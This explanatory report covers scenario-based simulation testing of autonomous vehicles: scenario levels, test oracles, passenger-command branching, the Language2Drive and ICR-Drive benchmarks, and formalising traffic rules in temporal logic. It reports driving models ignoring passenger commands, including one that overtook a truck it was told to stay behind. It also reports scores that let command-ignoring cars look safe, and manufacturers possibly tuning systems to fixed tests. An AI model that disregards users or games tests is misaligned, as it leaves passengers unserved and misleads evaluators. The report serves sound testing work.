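# Scenario-based testing of autonomous vehicles for rule violations and harm before deployment

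## What a simulated driving scenario is and what a test run contains

In scenario-based testing, developers put a self-driving vehicle through chosen traffic situations, mostly in simulation, and judge its behaviour in each one. They do this before the vehicle carries passengers, and regulators increasingly expect it. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their vehicles comply with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and their simulation tools will have to meet credibility criteria.

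Developers test the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving while the system is engaged. The term covers Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. A person must be ready to take over at Level 3, but the system must handle its own failures at Levels 4 and 5.

Every ADS below Level 5 also has an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) includes the vehicle's own speed, computing power and sensing ability among those conditions. The ODD affects how to interpret a test result. If a user switches on a motorway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign, ISO classes the event as misuse, though developers still have to consider misuse they could reasonably have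 foreseen.

### From test miles to scenarios

Makers of driver-assistance features could show that the features worked by driving many miles. This is too expensive for an automated driving system (ADS), because serious crashes are so rare per mile that a fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions or even billions of miles to show an improvement on human drivers. Neurohr and Möhlmann (2022), in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems*, add that without further arguments, the fleet would have to repeat those miles for every modified version of the system.

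Most of those miles would also be uninformative, because nothing happens for long stretches of a typical motorway journey. Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* that the scenario-based approach leaves these stretches out, and they put the usual length of a scenario at around 10 seconds. Someone then has to decide which scenarios are worth simulating. A short official list is a poor way to do this, since Riedmaier and colleagues expect manufacturers to tune their systems to any small fixed set of tests, so that the results stop reflecting how the vehicle really drives.

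### Scenes, scenarios and a yellow light

A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, every road user and the relations among them at one instant. A scenario strings scenes together over time. ISO 21448 defines it as a description of how the scenes follow one another, including actions, events, and the goals and values that apply (a goal might be to stay between the lane markings). ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO 34501, defines a scenario more briefly as a sequence of scenes, usually including the ADS or its vehicle and their interactions during the driving task. According to a note in that standard, both definitions mean the same. But a description of events is different from the events themselves, and the difference causes some problems later in this report.

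In an example scenario, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) is 45 m from the stop line at a junction when the traffic light turns yellow. The yellow lasts 3 seconds. A pedestrian waits at a crossing 5 m beyond the line.

If the car holds its speed, it reaches the line after 45 / 13.9 = 3.24 seconds, which is 0.24 seconds into red. It reaches the crossing at 3.60 seconds. To stop exactly at the line it needs a steady deceleration of

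v² / 2d = 13.9² / (2 × 45) ≈ 2.1 m/s²

where v is the speed and d the distance. A car on a dry road can brake much harder than that. The figure ignores any delay before the brakes act; a delay of half a second would use up 7 m of road and raise the requirement to about 2.5 m/s².

The yellow light at 45 m makes a reasonable test because a car that does not react to it commits a violation by crossing on red. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn against tests that a vehicle can pass without adapting. In their example, the car can clear a green light at its present speed, so the tester cannot tell whether a pass came from appropriate driving or recklessness.

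### Four levels of description

Engineers describe a situation like this at four levels of detail. These levels are usually associated with PEGASUS, a German research project on testing and approving highly automated vehicles. The project ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy, according to the German Aerospace Center's project page, *PEGASUS*. The project's example application was a "highway chauffeur", which Form (2018) described as a Level 3 function for motorways at up to 130 km/h.

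Scenarios can be described at four levels of abstraction, only three of which date from the time of the PEGASUS project. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed the functional, logical and concrete levels because experts discussing hazards need plain language, engineers writing requirements need ranges of values, and a simulator needs one exact value for every parameter. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) dates the first definition of the abstract level, which sits between functional and logical, to 2021, after PEGASUS had ended.

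A **functional scenario** describes a situation in ordinary language that people can discuss but a computer cannot run. For example: "A car approaches a junction in town. The light turns yellow when the car is close enough that it has to respond but too far away to get through. A pedestrian is waiting to cross."

**Abstract.** An abstract scenario is formal and machine-readable, but it states only the constraints that matter and leaves everything else open. For the yellow light the essential constraint is

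d > v × t

where t is the length of the yellow. In words: a car that keeps its speed will arrive after the light has turned red. Add a signal that changes from green to yellow and a pedestrian at a crossing beyond the line, and the description is complete. It names no map, no speed and no type of car. Infinitely many situations fit it, and ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of the documentation for the scenario language OpenSCENARIO, notes that no finite set of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one.

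A **logical scenario** lists the parameters and gives each a range, sometimes with a probability distribution. Riedmaier and colleagues sort the parameters into five layers: the road, the traffic infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, the moving and movable objects, and the environment.

**Concrete.** A concrete scenario has one fixed value for each parameter, so a simulator can run it.

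| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when the yellow begins | 40–60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Distance to the stop line | 20–70 m | 45 m |
| Length of the yellow | 3–4 s | 3 s |
| Distance from the line to the crossing | 3–8 m | 5 m |

Even a coarse grid over these ranges, in steps of 5 km/h, 5 m, half a second and 1 m, yields 990 concrete scenarios. Many of them don't create the intended dilemma. At 50 km/h and 40 m, with a 3-second yellow, the car crosses after 2.88 seconds, while the light is still yellow. Menzel and colleagues allowed for this by letting a logical scenario include conditions that link its parameters. Neurohr and colleagues found that practitioners largely ignored the option, and the standard file format for logical scenarios left it out. This is a good reason to write the abstract version as well, since a program can use it to reject samples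 that break the intended relation.

Neurohr and colleagues point out that the 2018 definition does not settle whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the entire course of events, so they define the term separately for after and before a run. After a run, a concrete scenario is a function C: T → S, which assigns a scene from the set S to each moment in the time span T. Before a run, it is a starting scene plus settings, and the rest depends on the models that move the vehicles and people. The right-hand column of the table is concrete in this second sense. From that starting point, one ADS may brake and another may drive on, giving two different histories of the same test. Testers cannot write down the full history in advance because they run the test to find out how the ADS behaves.

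### Inside a test run

A scenario becomes a test case when someone adds pass/fail criteria, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). ISO 34505, *Road vehicles* (2025), calls for more documentation: an identifier, the objective, the inputs, the steps, the test platform and the expected results.

To set the run's initial state, the simulator loads the map, places the car in its lane and the pedestrian on the kerb, and sets the signal to green. A tester would probably start the car perhaps 100 m from the line, so that the ADS is driving steadily before the light changes. A trigger then turns the light yellow. Tying the trigger to the car's position works better than using a timer, because if the ADS approaches more slowly than planned, a timer will change the light while the car is still 50 or 60 m from the line, and the tester will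 have run a different scenario.

From there the run proceeds in small time steps. Li and colleagues write the state of the vehicle at step i as q_i and the state of everything around it as s_i. Two functions produce the next step:

q_(i+1) = π_e(q_i, s_i)

s_(i+1) = π_o(q_i, s_i)

The first function represents the vehicle with the system under test, here the ADS. The ADS outputs steering, throttle and brake commands, and a model of the car's physics turns them into motion. The second function moves the surroundings. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at a constant 50 km/h advances 1.39 m per step. After 30 steps, the light is red and the car is still 3.3 m short of the stop line.

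The other road users can follow a script or react to the car under test. A scripted pedestrian steps off the kerb at a set moment whatever the car does, while a reactive one might see the car coming and wait. Scripts are easier to repeat, but they can create crashes that no driver could have avoided. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of one method that gave other vehicles random starting positions and constant speeds, in which those vehicles were responsible for all 1,109 accidents generated. Making the other vehicles reactive does not solve the problem by itself. In a manual review of 192 accidents from AV-Fuzzer, a tool whose simulated vehicles respond to the car under test, those vehicles were at fault in 151. Someone therefore has to work out who caused the simulated crashes before a raw count of them is much use for judging an ADS.

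The simulator saves the states from every step as a trace, which records positions, speeds, signal colours and whatever else the tester needs. The recording has to cover the whole manoeuvre. A car that brakes at 2.1 m/s² from 50 km/h takes about 6.5 seconds to stop, so a run that ended when the yellow light ended would miss more than half of the braking.

Finally, a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether the run passed or failed, checks the trace and returns a verdict for each property under test. Suppose the car held its speed and the pedestrian stayed on the kerb. An oracle that checks only for collisions passes the run, but one that also checks the signal, using a rule that a program can evaluate, fails the same run because the car crossed the line 0.24 seconds into red. Li and colleagues also let the tester specify a target state for the end of the run. This catches a car that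 brakes hard and stops 30 m before the line, which most people would want to fail even though it has neither hit anyone nor run a red light.

### Open loop and closed loop

The run described so far is a closed-loop simulation, in which the vehicle's actions change what happens next. In open-loop testing, the ADS produces outputs from recorded data, but these don't change the recording. The tester compares the outputs with what the original driver did.

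Suppose a human driver braked at 2.1 m/s² and stopped at the line, while an ADS fed with the recording commands only 1.5 m/s² throughout. The open-loop error is 0.6 m/s², which may seem tolerable. Each new frame still comes from the human's properly slowing car, so the effects of the weak braking never build up. In closed loop, the car brakes at 1.5 m/s² and needs 64 m to stop. It crosses the line at about 27 km/h, more than a second after the light turns red, and stops beyond the crossing.

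A related difficulty affects "shadow mode", in which manufacturers run an ADS in cars that people are driving. The ADS receives live sensor data but cannot control the car, and developers use simulation to judge what it would have done. Riedmaier and colleagues consider it a major weakness that other road users might have acted differently if the ADS had acted differently from the human, and the recording cannot show their response. A closed-loop simulator can generate that response, but its value depends on how realistic the simulated people are, whereas open-loop data come from real traffic.

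### The planner alone or the whole sensor chain

An ADS typically works in stages. Sensors collect data, perception software identifies what is around the vehicle, and a planner chooses the path and speed. (Some newer systems merge the stages into one neural network.) A simulation can test all of these stages or only the planner.

To test the planner alone, the simulator tells it directly that the signal is yellow, the stop line is 45.0 m ahead and one pedestrian is on the kerb. Such perfect information exists only in simulation. ISO notes in its 2022 safety standard that a real vehicle perceives an incomplete, inaccurate and potentially erroneous version of the scene. To test the whole chain, the simulator also generates sensor data, such as camera images of a traffic light with the sun behind it, and the perception software processes that data, so its errors become part of the test.

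The choice can change whether the car passes the test. If glare delays recognition of the yellow light by one second, the car travels 13.9 m before it reacts. It then has 31.1 m left and must brake at 3.1 m/s² instead of 2.1. A planner limited to gentle braking of, say, 2.5 m/s² would pass when the simulator supplies the light's state directly, but would run the light when it has to rely on the camera.

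A halfway option degrades the simulator's perfect list of objects to imitate a sensor's physical effects. ASAM (2021) reported that in PEGASUS simulation work, only these object-based sensor models gave results that engineers could compare between simulators. Sensor models that trace individual rays through a virtual world need standardised 3D shapes and material definitions, which PEGASUS did not explore in depth.

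## How a scenario branches on the commands a user gives

Passengers give the car instructions, which the yellow-light example has so far left out. They pick a destination, and some newer systems also accept sentences such as "turn left at this intersection". The same traffic situation can then end in several ways depending on the instruction, and testers need to run each of them.

A **command** is an instruction or setting that a user chooses, such as a destination, a manoeuvre, a speed or a driving style. A **decision point** is a moment in a scenario at which the user could give different commands, and a **branch** is the run that follows from one of them. In the notation used earlier for a simulation step, the vehicle's function gains a third input:

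q_(i+1) = π_e(q_i, s_i, c)

where c is the command in force. The function for the surroundings stays as it was, because other road users react to what the car does and never hear the command.

Runs also split for reasons unrelated to the user, such as traffic (the pedestrian may step out or wait) and chance (the simulator may draw a different random number for sensor noise). Testers can weight these splits by how often they occur on real roads, so that a very rare one counts for little in an average. Weighting commands this way would be risky. A passenger who suddenly feels ill may give a command that hardly anyone uses, and a car that handles common commands well may still fail that passenger. Testers therefore need to judge each command branch separately.

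### Three commands at the yellow light

The car is again travelling at 50 km/h, 45 m from the stop line, when the light turns yellow for 3 seconds. The decision point is the moment the light turns yellow.

If the user says "Keep going" as the car approaches a red light, a car that takes the command literally holds its speed, crosses the line on red and fails the signal check. A better ADS would take the command to mean "carry on straight ahead", so it would brake, wait at the line and go straight on when the light turns green.

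The command **"Stop here"** is ambiguous because "here" could mean as soon as possible or at the line. If the car immediately brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 24 m and stands in the lane 21 m short of the line, where a following driver may not expect it. If it brakes gently, it stops at the line. The tester has to decide beforehand which response counts as obeying.

Suppose the user says **"Turn right"** and the car needs to slow to 20 km/h for the corner. Braking evenly at 1.8 m/s², it reaches the line after 4.6 seconds, 1.6 seconds after the light turns red. Where the law allows a right turn on red after a full stop, the car may stop, check the crossing and turn. Elsewhere it has to wait for green.

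An ADS that gives the traffic light priority over the user's command would stop at the line in all three branches. If the tester ends the runs there, the three traces look the same, and the tester can't tell whether the ADS registered the command. The runs have to continue until the light is green again, when the car should go straight, stay put or turn, depending on the command.

A decision point 40 m before the stop line gives a cleaner comparison. From there, a car that holds its speed crosses the line on yellow, and a car that brakes needs only 2.4 m/s² to stop at it. Where the law lets drivers enter on yellow, "keep going" and "stop here" are both lawful and feasible, so neither the law nor the car's braking limits would justify disobeying the command.

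### What has to stay the same between branches

If the tester changes anything besides the command, a difference between two branches could come from that other change. The most thorough attempt to prevent this is *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are neural networks that take camera images and language as input and output driving actions. Both branches start with the same map, the same positions and speeds of every road user, the same history and the same random seed (the number that starts the simulator's random number generator). The history matters because many VLAs take earlier camera frames as input as well as the current one.

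The researchers also don't give the model the destination, the future path or any turn signal from the navigation system. Otherwise, a model could pass without using the command, for example by following a navigation arrow that pointed left in one run and straight ahead in the other.

However, only the starting conditions can be equal. In the 40 m example, the braking car is about 1.2 m behind the other after one second and about 10 m behind after 2.88 seconds, when the other car crosses the line. From then on the cameras record different scenes. A simulated pedestrian who reacts to traffic may step out in front of the braking car but stay on the kerb in the other run. These differences are part of the command's effect, so the tester should leave them in. Forcing the pedestrian to do the same thing in both branches would make the runs more similar but less realistic.

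### Writing alternatives in a scenario language

Testers can write such alternatives in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a declarative language from the standards body ASAM. The tester states what must be true of a run, and a software tool finds a run that fits. The standard's chapter *7.6 Semantics* does not specify how the tool should choose the next step. ASAM allows the tool to produce either a single fitting run or a representative variety.

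Writers combine small pieces of behaviour with three operators. "Serial" puts one piece after another, "parallel" makes two pieces hold over the same stretch of time, and "one_of" offers alternatives. The "one_of" operator doesn't ensure that every user command is tested, because a run satisfies it as soon as it satisfies any one alternative. A tool could generate a hundred runs in which the car stops and none in which it turns right. The operator also doesn't record whether the choice came from the user, the traffic or the tool.

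An enumeration, which ASAM defines as a type with a finite set of named values, suits commands better:

`enum user_command: [keep_going, stop_here, turn_right]`

The tester can then set the command to each value in turn and know that every branch has run.

In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) presented what they believe is the first open-source tool for turning OpenSCENARIO DSL descriptions into simulations. In their main example, car 1 overtakes car 2. Car 1 starts 10 to 20 m behind car 2 in the same lane, moves to the lane on the left, gets ahead, and ends 5 to 10 m in front of car 2 in the same lane.

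RoadLogic first converts this text into a state machine whose transitions carry the conditions. A logic solver then searches for a plan that meets these conditions in order, on a grid with cells one metre long and one lane wide. The plan supplies waypoints, and a motion planner drives the simulated cars through them along physically possible paths. A monitor built from the same state machine then checks the recorded run against the description. If they don't match, RoadLogic discards the run and makes a new plan.

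RoadLogic generated ten runs for each of seven descriptions, and every run matched its description. But the runs were very similar to one another, because the solver tended to make a new plan by changing only the last step of the old one. When the researchers chose starting distances and other parameters at random and generated 50 runs per description, the runs varied more, but some didn't match their description and others timed out. RoadLogic doesn't yet handle events or non-highway roads, so it could not produce the yellow light at a junction.

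The tool also found a run that satisfied the overtaking description but was not the intended manoeuvre. Car 1 moved to the left lane and stayed there, and car 2 moved in behind it. This met all the conditions because none required car 2 to keep its lane. Command branches can have the same flaw. If the only condition for "turn right" is that the car ends up on the street to the right, a car that drives straight on, turns round and comes back also passes.

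### How fast the tree grows

If a user can choose from b commands at each of n decision points, the scenario has bⁿ paths. Three commands at five decision points give 3⁵ = 243 paths.

That is manageable, but each path also needs values for speed, distance, weather and so on. Eight parameters with four values each make 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and the total is

243 × 65,536 = 15,925,248 runs.

If each run covers one minute of driving, this comes to about 30 years of simulated time. A sixth decision point would triple that. If the car accepts free-form speech, differences in wording add more paths. With three ways of phrasing each command, there are nine possible sentences at each decision point and 9⁵ = 59,049 paths, even without varying any parameters.

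The 243 paths share their beginnings, so a simulator that can save its state at each decision point and resume from there needs to run 364 stretches of road instead of 1,458. The saved state has to include the ADS's memory, or the resumed run will start from a different history. Some paths also drop out, because a car that has turned right never reaches the next decision point on the original road. The tree still grows exponentially, so testers usually have to sample from it when it is large.

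Counting paths can also overstate how much has been tested. If an ADS ignores commands and everything else is equal, all 243 paths produce the same run, and a developer could report one pass as 243. Someone has to check that the commands change what the car does before the size of a command tree means anything.

### Pairs of opposite commands

Language2Drive builds its tests from paired counterfactual units, each with one starting situation and two feasible commands that cannot both be carried out. Examples include turning left or going straight, passing a slow truck or staying behind it, and parking in space B204 or B205. In longer tasks, the two commands give the same two stops in opposite orders.

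A program judges each run against criteria that the researchers fixed in advance, so the car doesn't have to copy a reference path. To park in B204, by default, the car's outline has to lie inside the space to within 0.2 m, its heading has to be within 15 degrees, and its speed has to stay below 0.2 m/s for 3 seconds. If the command is to hold a certain speed along a stretch of road, the car has to drive the whole stretch, so a car that stops before the stretch begins doesn't pass.

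The strict verdict for a run is a product of six yes-or-no checks:

s = O_own × (1 − O_other) × S × P × T × H

O_own is 1 if the car did what the user asked. O_other is 1 if the car met the criterion for the opposite command, and the product is then zero. The other letters stand for safety, progress, timing and stability, and the run fails if any check fails.

You and colleagues then calculate two scores from the verdicts s₀ and s₁ for the two commands in each pair:

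SISR = 100 × average of (s₀ + s₁) / 2

CFPS = 100 × average of (s₀ × s₁)

SISR (Strict Instruction Success Rate) is the percentage of commands that the car carried out. CFPS (Counterfactual Paired Success) is the percentage of command pairs in which it carried out both. If a test pairs "turn left" with "go straight", a car that always turns left succeeds in every left-turn run and fails all the others, so it scores 50 on SISR and 0 on CFPS. The gap between the scores is always half the percentage of pairs with exactly one success.

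### What the systems did

The researchers built 64 pairs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and phrased each command in three ways, which gave 192 pairs of runs (384 runs) for each system. Across the six main systems, 93.2% of the successful runs were paired with a run that the system failed. LMDrive carried out the most commands, with an SISR of 12.24, but never succeeded in both runs of a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each did so in two of the 192 pairs.

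Only 118 of the 2,304 runs succeeded, and 110 of those successes (93.2%) were unpaired, meaning the system failed on the other command in the pair. When successes are this rare, two seldom fall in the same pair. If each system's chances on the two commands were unrelated, the same success rates would leave about 91% of successes unpaired. These systems rarely do what the user asks, but the 93.2% figure alone is not enough to conclude that they disregard the user's words.

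The strict criteria also explain part of the failure. Under looser rules, which accept, for example, a car that gets near the right exit, SimLingo completed 35.9% of the CARLA pairs and Alpamayo 1.5 completed 30.7%. These rules don't always require the car to fail the opposite criterion, so the percentages probably overstate the systems' performance somewhat.

Comparing the paths gives better evidence that the commands have little effect. In a separate test on recorded traffic, the two reference paths in a pair differed by 3.96 m on average, but the paths that four models predicted for the two commands differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 m.

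The researchers also ran 30 pairs in scenes they selected from existing computer reconstructions of real roads and traffic. Of the eight systems tested, only the four below carried out any command under the strict criteria.

| System | Runs with no collision and no departure from the road | Progress along the reference path (0–100) | SISR | CFPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 100% | 97.2 | 11.7 | 0 |
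| Alpamayo2-Super | 93.3% | 97.1 | 13.3 | 0 |
| SimLingo | 68.3% | 83.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| AutoVLA | 41.7% | 76.9 | 1.7 | 0 |

Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety record but did not complete a single pair. On the speed tasks, its average speed typically differed by only 0.21 km/h between the two commands. Some of these tasks required very precise speed control. For example, one pair required 19.25–20.75 km/h in one run and 21.25–22.75 km/h in the other. But Alpamayo 1.5 also failed both runs of a pair with wider bands, 3–7 km/h and 8–12 km/h, which SimLingo completed.

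Wording also affected the results. SimLingo passed with "Turn left at this intersection" but failed the safety check in the same place with "At this intersection, go left". No system in CARLA completed any pair under all three phrasings. The six systems did even worse on programs with several steps, with no strict success in 504 runs that involved visiting places in order, choosing a fallback or returning to a remembered place. A tree with five decision points requires much the same ability to carry out a series of instructions to the end.

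### Why a car that ignores commands can look safe

The safety measure in the table counts collisions and departures from the road, not whether the car follows the command. A car that stops at the yellow light 40 m away whatever the command breaks no rule and hits nobody in either branch, so an oracle that checks only rules and harm passes both runs.

A vehicle can also get a high progress score without following the command. In one of the reconstructed scenes, the two commands were to keep the lane and to move one lane left. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100 for progress in both runs, although it never completed the lane change. The scoring program accepts any position within 5 m of the reference path, and a neighbouring lane is usually closer than that.

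The researchers suggest that training may produce this behaviour. Developers often train a driving model on recordings in which each scene comes with one expert path and one sentence describing it. The model can predict the path from the road and traffic alone, so it doesn't need to use the sentence. To fix this, the researchers propose training on several possible actions from the same starting scene, each with its own command.

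Ignoring commands could also cause harm, even though the measured runs were harmless. In one CARLA scene, the user told Alpamayo 1.5 to stay behind a slow truck and not overtake it, but the car overtook it. A passenger might have a reason for such a command that the cameras cannot capture.

### What success on a pair leaves open

You et al. prove that a car that ignores commands must score zero on CFPS if everything else in the two runs is identical. Such a car produces the same trace in both runs, and one trace cannot satisfy two mutually exclusive criteria.

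The proviso is demanding, because a car that ignores the command can still complete a pair by chance. If it turns left with probability p and otherwise goes straight, and its choices in the two runs are independent, it completes a pair with probability p(1 − p). This reaches 25% when p is one half, far above any strict score in the study. Giving both runs the same seed may not prevent this, because programs running side by side can draw random numbers in a different order. Showing that the command caused the behaviour would require repeated runs with the command removed or swapped for another. The researchers ran such controls on only three of the reconstructed pairs, and the main comparisons use a single seed.

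A failed pair also doesn't show whether the model disregarded the command or understood it but steered badly. CFPS doesn't measure how the car handles a dangerous request, because both commands in a pair are feasible and safe. The benchmark has only six exploratory cases of dangerous requests.

### Misleading and reworded commands

Older tests mixed misleading commands into ordinary driving. *LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a driving model of the same name and LangAuto, a set of CARLA routes on which the car receives directions in plain language. About 5% of the instructions are misleading, such as a command to change to the left lane on a single-lane road. Each lasts one or two seconds, and the car should drive safely until the next correct instruction arrives. In one example, the model received a command to turn right while in a left-only lane. It slowed down and kept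 to a safe path.

However, LangAuto scores the route as a whole and has no separate score for rejecting misleading commands. A car that ignored every command would reject all the misleading ones, and a car that takes more than two seconds to respond might do the same.

In the same work, when the researchers added warnings such as "Watch for walkers up front", one version of LMDrive committed 0.50 red-light violations per kilometre, down from 0.92, and its collisions with other vehicles fell by about half. LMDrive can therefore respond to language, but its failure to complete any pair in Language2Drive suggests that it does so unreliably.

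*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) studied that unreliability by repeating LangAuto routes with the same map, weather, traffic and seed, and changing only the text of the commands. Each route had 32 variants: eight paraphrases, eight vague versions ("Make a turn up ahead"), eight with typing errors or odd capitals, and eight that contradicted the route ("Ignore the navigation and turn right").

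LMDrive's driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and drops with each collision or traffic violation. On routes shorter than 150 m, the driving score fell from 70.4 to 55.5 with paraphrases and to 36.8 with contradictory commands. On routes longer than 500 m, it rose from 35.6 to 40.8 with paraphrases and to 45.1 with typing errors. Typing errors should not improve driving, so the gain is another sign of instability.

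The low scores under contradictory commands are harder to interpret than a failed pair in Language2Drive. Hamid and colleagues treat the original route as correct, so a car fails if it turns right when told to ignore the navigation. But if the speaker were the passenger and the turn were safe, many people would want the car to obey.

The results also show why infraction scores need to be read alongside distance driven. With vague commands on the long routes, the infraction score of a second model, BEVDriver, improved from 0.82 to 0.95, but the model completed only 32% of the route instead of 60%, so it had much less road on which to break a rule.

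## How driving rules are turned into checks a computer can run

Scoring infractions requires a program that can recognise them, called a test oracle. Legislators write traffic law for people, who fill its gaps with common sense, but an oracle needs a **formal specification**, a rule written in logic precise enough for a program to check against the trace of a run. Whoever writes the specification has to settle many points that the law leaves open, and a small mistake can make the oracle pass dangerous driving or fail lawful driving.

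### Signals, predicates and time

Researchers often write these specifications in signal temporal logic, which works directly on the numbers in a trace. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys several options, including signal temporal logic and deontic logic, which deals with obligations and permissions.

A signal is any quantity that has a value at every moment of a run. The yellow-light scenario uses three: the car's speed v, the colour of the light, and the distance d from the front of the car to the stop line, which becomes negative once the front crosses the line. A predicate is a statement about signals that is true or false at each moment, such as "v < 50 km/h" or "the light is red". Predicates can be combined with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). An "if … then" statement counts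 as true whenever its "if" part is false, which causes a problem discussed later.

Three operators describe what happens over time:

- **Always** (G, for "globally"). G(v < 50) is true if the car stays below 50 km/h for the whole run.
- **Eventually** (F). F(v < 0.5) is true if the car practically stops at some point.
- **Until** (U). (v < 0.5) U green is true if the car stays put until the light turns green, and the light does turn green.

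Each operator can have a time bound. For example, F[0,3](v < 0.5) requires the car to stop within three seconds, where a speed v below 0.5 counts as stopped. Without the bound, a car that ran a red light and parked ten minutes later would satisfy "eventually stops".

A first attempt at a red-light rule might be "always, if the light is red, the car is before the line":

G(red → d > 0)

### By how much a run passes or fails

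Signal temporal logic can also produce a number, called **robustness**, that tells by how much a run satisfied or violated a formula. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, a tool for testing an ADS against traffic law, use the standard definitions:

- The robustness of a predicate is its margin. For d > 0 it is d, and for v < 50 it is 50 − v.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger.
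- "Always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" the maximum.

"Until" combines the two. For each moment in the time bound, the program takes the smaller of the second condition's value at that moment and the first condition's lowest value so far. The largest of these results is the robustness.

Suppose the car holds 50 km/h from 45 m, and the program checks the trace once a second for four seconds. "If red, then d > 0" means the same as "not red, or d > 0", so at each step the program takes the larger of the values for "not red" and "d > 0". A colour has no margin, so the program assigns "not red" plus infinity when it is true and minus infinity when it is false.

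| Time | Light | d > 0 | Not red | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | yellow | 45.0 | +∞ | +∞ |
| 1 s | yellow | 31.1 | +∞ | +∞ |
| 2 s | yellow | 17.2 | +∞ | +∞ |
| 3 s | red | 3.3 | −∞ | 3.3 |
| 4 s | red | −10.6 | −∞ | −10.6 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the last column, so the robustness is −10.6 m. The negative sign means that the run violated the formula.

A more negative robustness does not always mean a worse violation. If the recording ran for one more second, the robustness would drop to −24.4 m, although the car would have run the light no more badly. Because robustness is a minimum over time, it also ignores how long a violation lasts. Under an 80 km/h limit, touching 85 km/h for an instant scores −5, while driving at 84 km/h for ten minutes scores −4. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 formalised driving rules, addresses a similar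 problem in its rule about staying on the drivable area. The rule measures how much of the car is outside, but that area stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so the benchmark adds a term for the distance from the road.

The sign also depends on what the formula describes. Sun and colleagues calculate robustness for the violation ("eventually, speed exceeds 80"), so in their results a positive number means the car broke the law.

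### Checking the crossing instead of the position

The first attempt at the red-light rule has a worse defect than its units, because it can fail a car for entering on yellow even where that is legal. The car that holds its speed from 40 m instead of 45 m crosses the line on yellow and is 1.7 m past it when the light turns red. This makes d negative, so the formula fails the run.

The law restricts the act of crossing, and the formula restricts the car's position. To repair it, the tester can use one more operator, "next" (N), which refers to the following time step:

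G((d ≥ 0 ∧ N(d < 0)) → ¬red)

The check requires that the light not be red at any step when the car is at or before the line and will be past it one step later. The car from 40 m passes the check, the car from 45 m fails, and a car that stops exactly on the line passes.

This version still permits every crossing on yellow, but some laws don't. Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations allows vehicles that have already crossed the stop line to continue on yellow, but doesn't specify what other vehicles should do. Sun and colleagues infer that a car within 3.5 units (presumably metres) before the line must drop below 0.5 km/h within three time steps. Under their formula, the car that was 40 m from the line when the yellow began fails if it drives on. So does a car that was only 10 m away, although stopping in time from 50 km/h would take 9.6 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a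 dry road. Many human drivers would call that car's crossing unavoidable, and the formula needs a condition on speed and distance to allow it.

### A right turn on red

The third item of Article 38 prohibits vehicles from passing on red, except that vehicles turning right may pass if they don't hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. Sun and colleagues split this into two formulas, both of which must always be true. The first covers cars that are not turning right:

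(red ∧ near ∧ ¬right) → F[0,3](speed < 0.5)

The second covers right turns:

(red ∧ near ∧ right ∧ ¬vehicle ∧ ¬pedestrian) → F[0,2](speed > 0.5)

Here "near" means the stop line or junction is at most 2 units ahead, "vehicle" means a vehicle with priority is ahead, and "pedestrian" means a pedestrian with priority is ahead. Speeds are in km/h.

Article 38 permits the car to go, but the second formula requires it to move within two time steps. Sun and colleagues want to catch cars that hesitate for no reason, which is a fair thing to test, but hesitating on red is not illegal. The formulas also miss the offence that the provision describes. If the car turns right across a pedestrian's path, both formulas are true because their "if" parts are false. The first applies only if the car isn't turning right, and the second only if no pedestrian is ahead.

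A formula built on the act of crossing avoids both problems:

G((red ∧ d ≥ 0 ∧ N(d < 0)) → (right ∧ ¬vehicle ∧ ¬pedestrian))

| What the car does on red | Lawful under Article 38? | Sun and colleagues' two formulas | Crossing formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns right with the way clear | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Waits for green with the way clear | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Turns right in front of a pedestrian | No | Pass | Fail |

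The crossing formula checks for pedestrians only when the car passes the line. Covering someone who steps onto the crossing round the corner a second later requires another check that runs until the car has cleared the junction.

Researchers can reuse such a formula in another tool but interpret it differently. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate formalisation with the right-turn formula from LawBreaker in their paper on *ROMAN*, a later tool that generates scenarios likely to produce violations. They add red arrow signals and replace the numbers with named thresholds. Their English explanation includes the condition that the car has stopped before the line, but the formula only checks that the line is close. They also read the bound on "eventually" as a distance, whereas Sun and colleagues read it as a number of time steps.

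### Vague words

Some provisions are hard to formalise. Sun and colleagues examined 60 provisions of the Chinese regulations and could express 57 in their language. Those they left out included a duty to obey ferry staff's instructions. They could test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway tracks and arrow lights.

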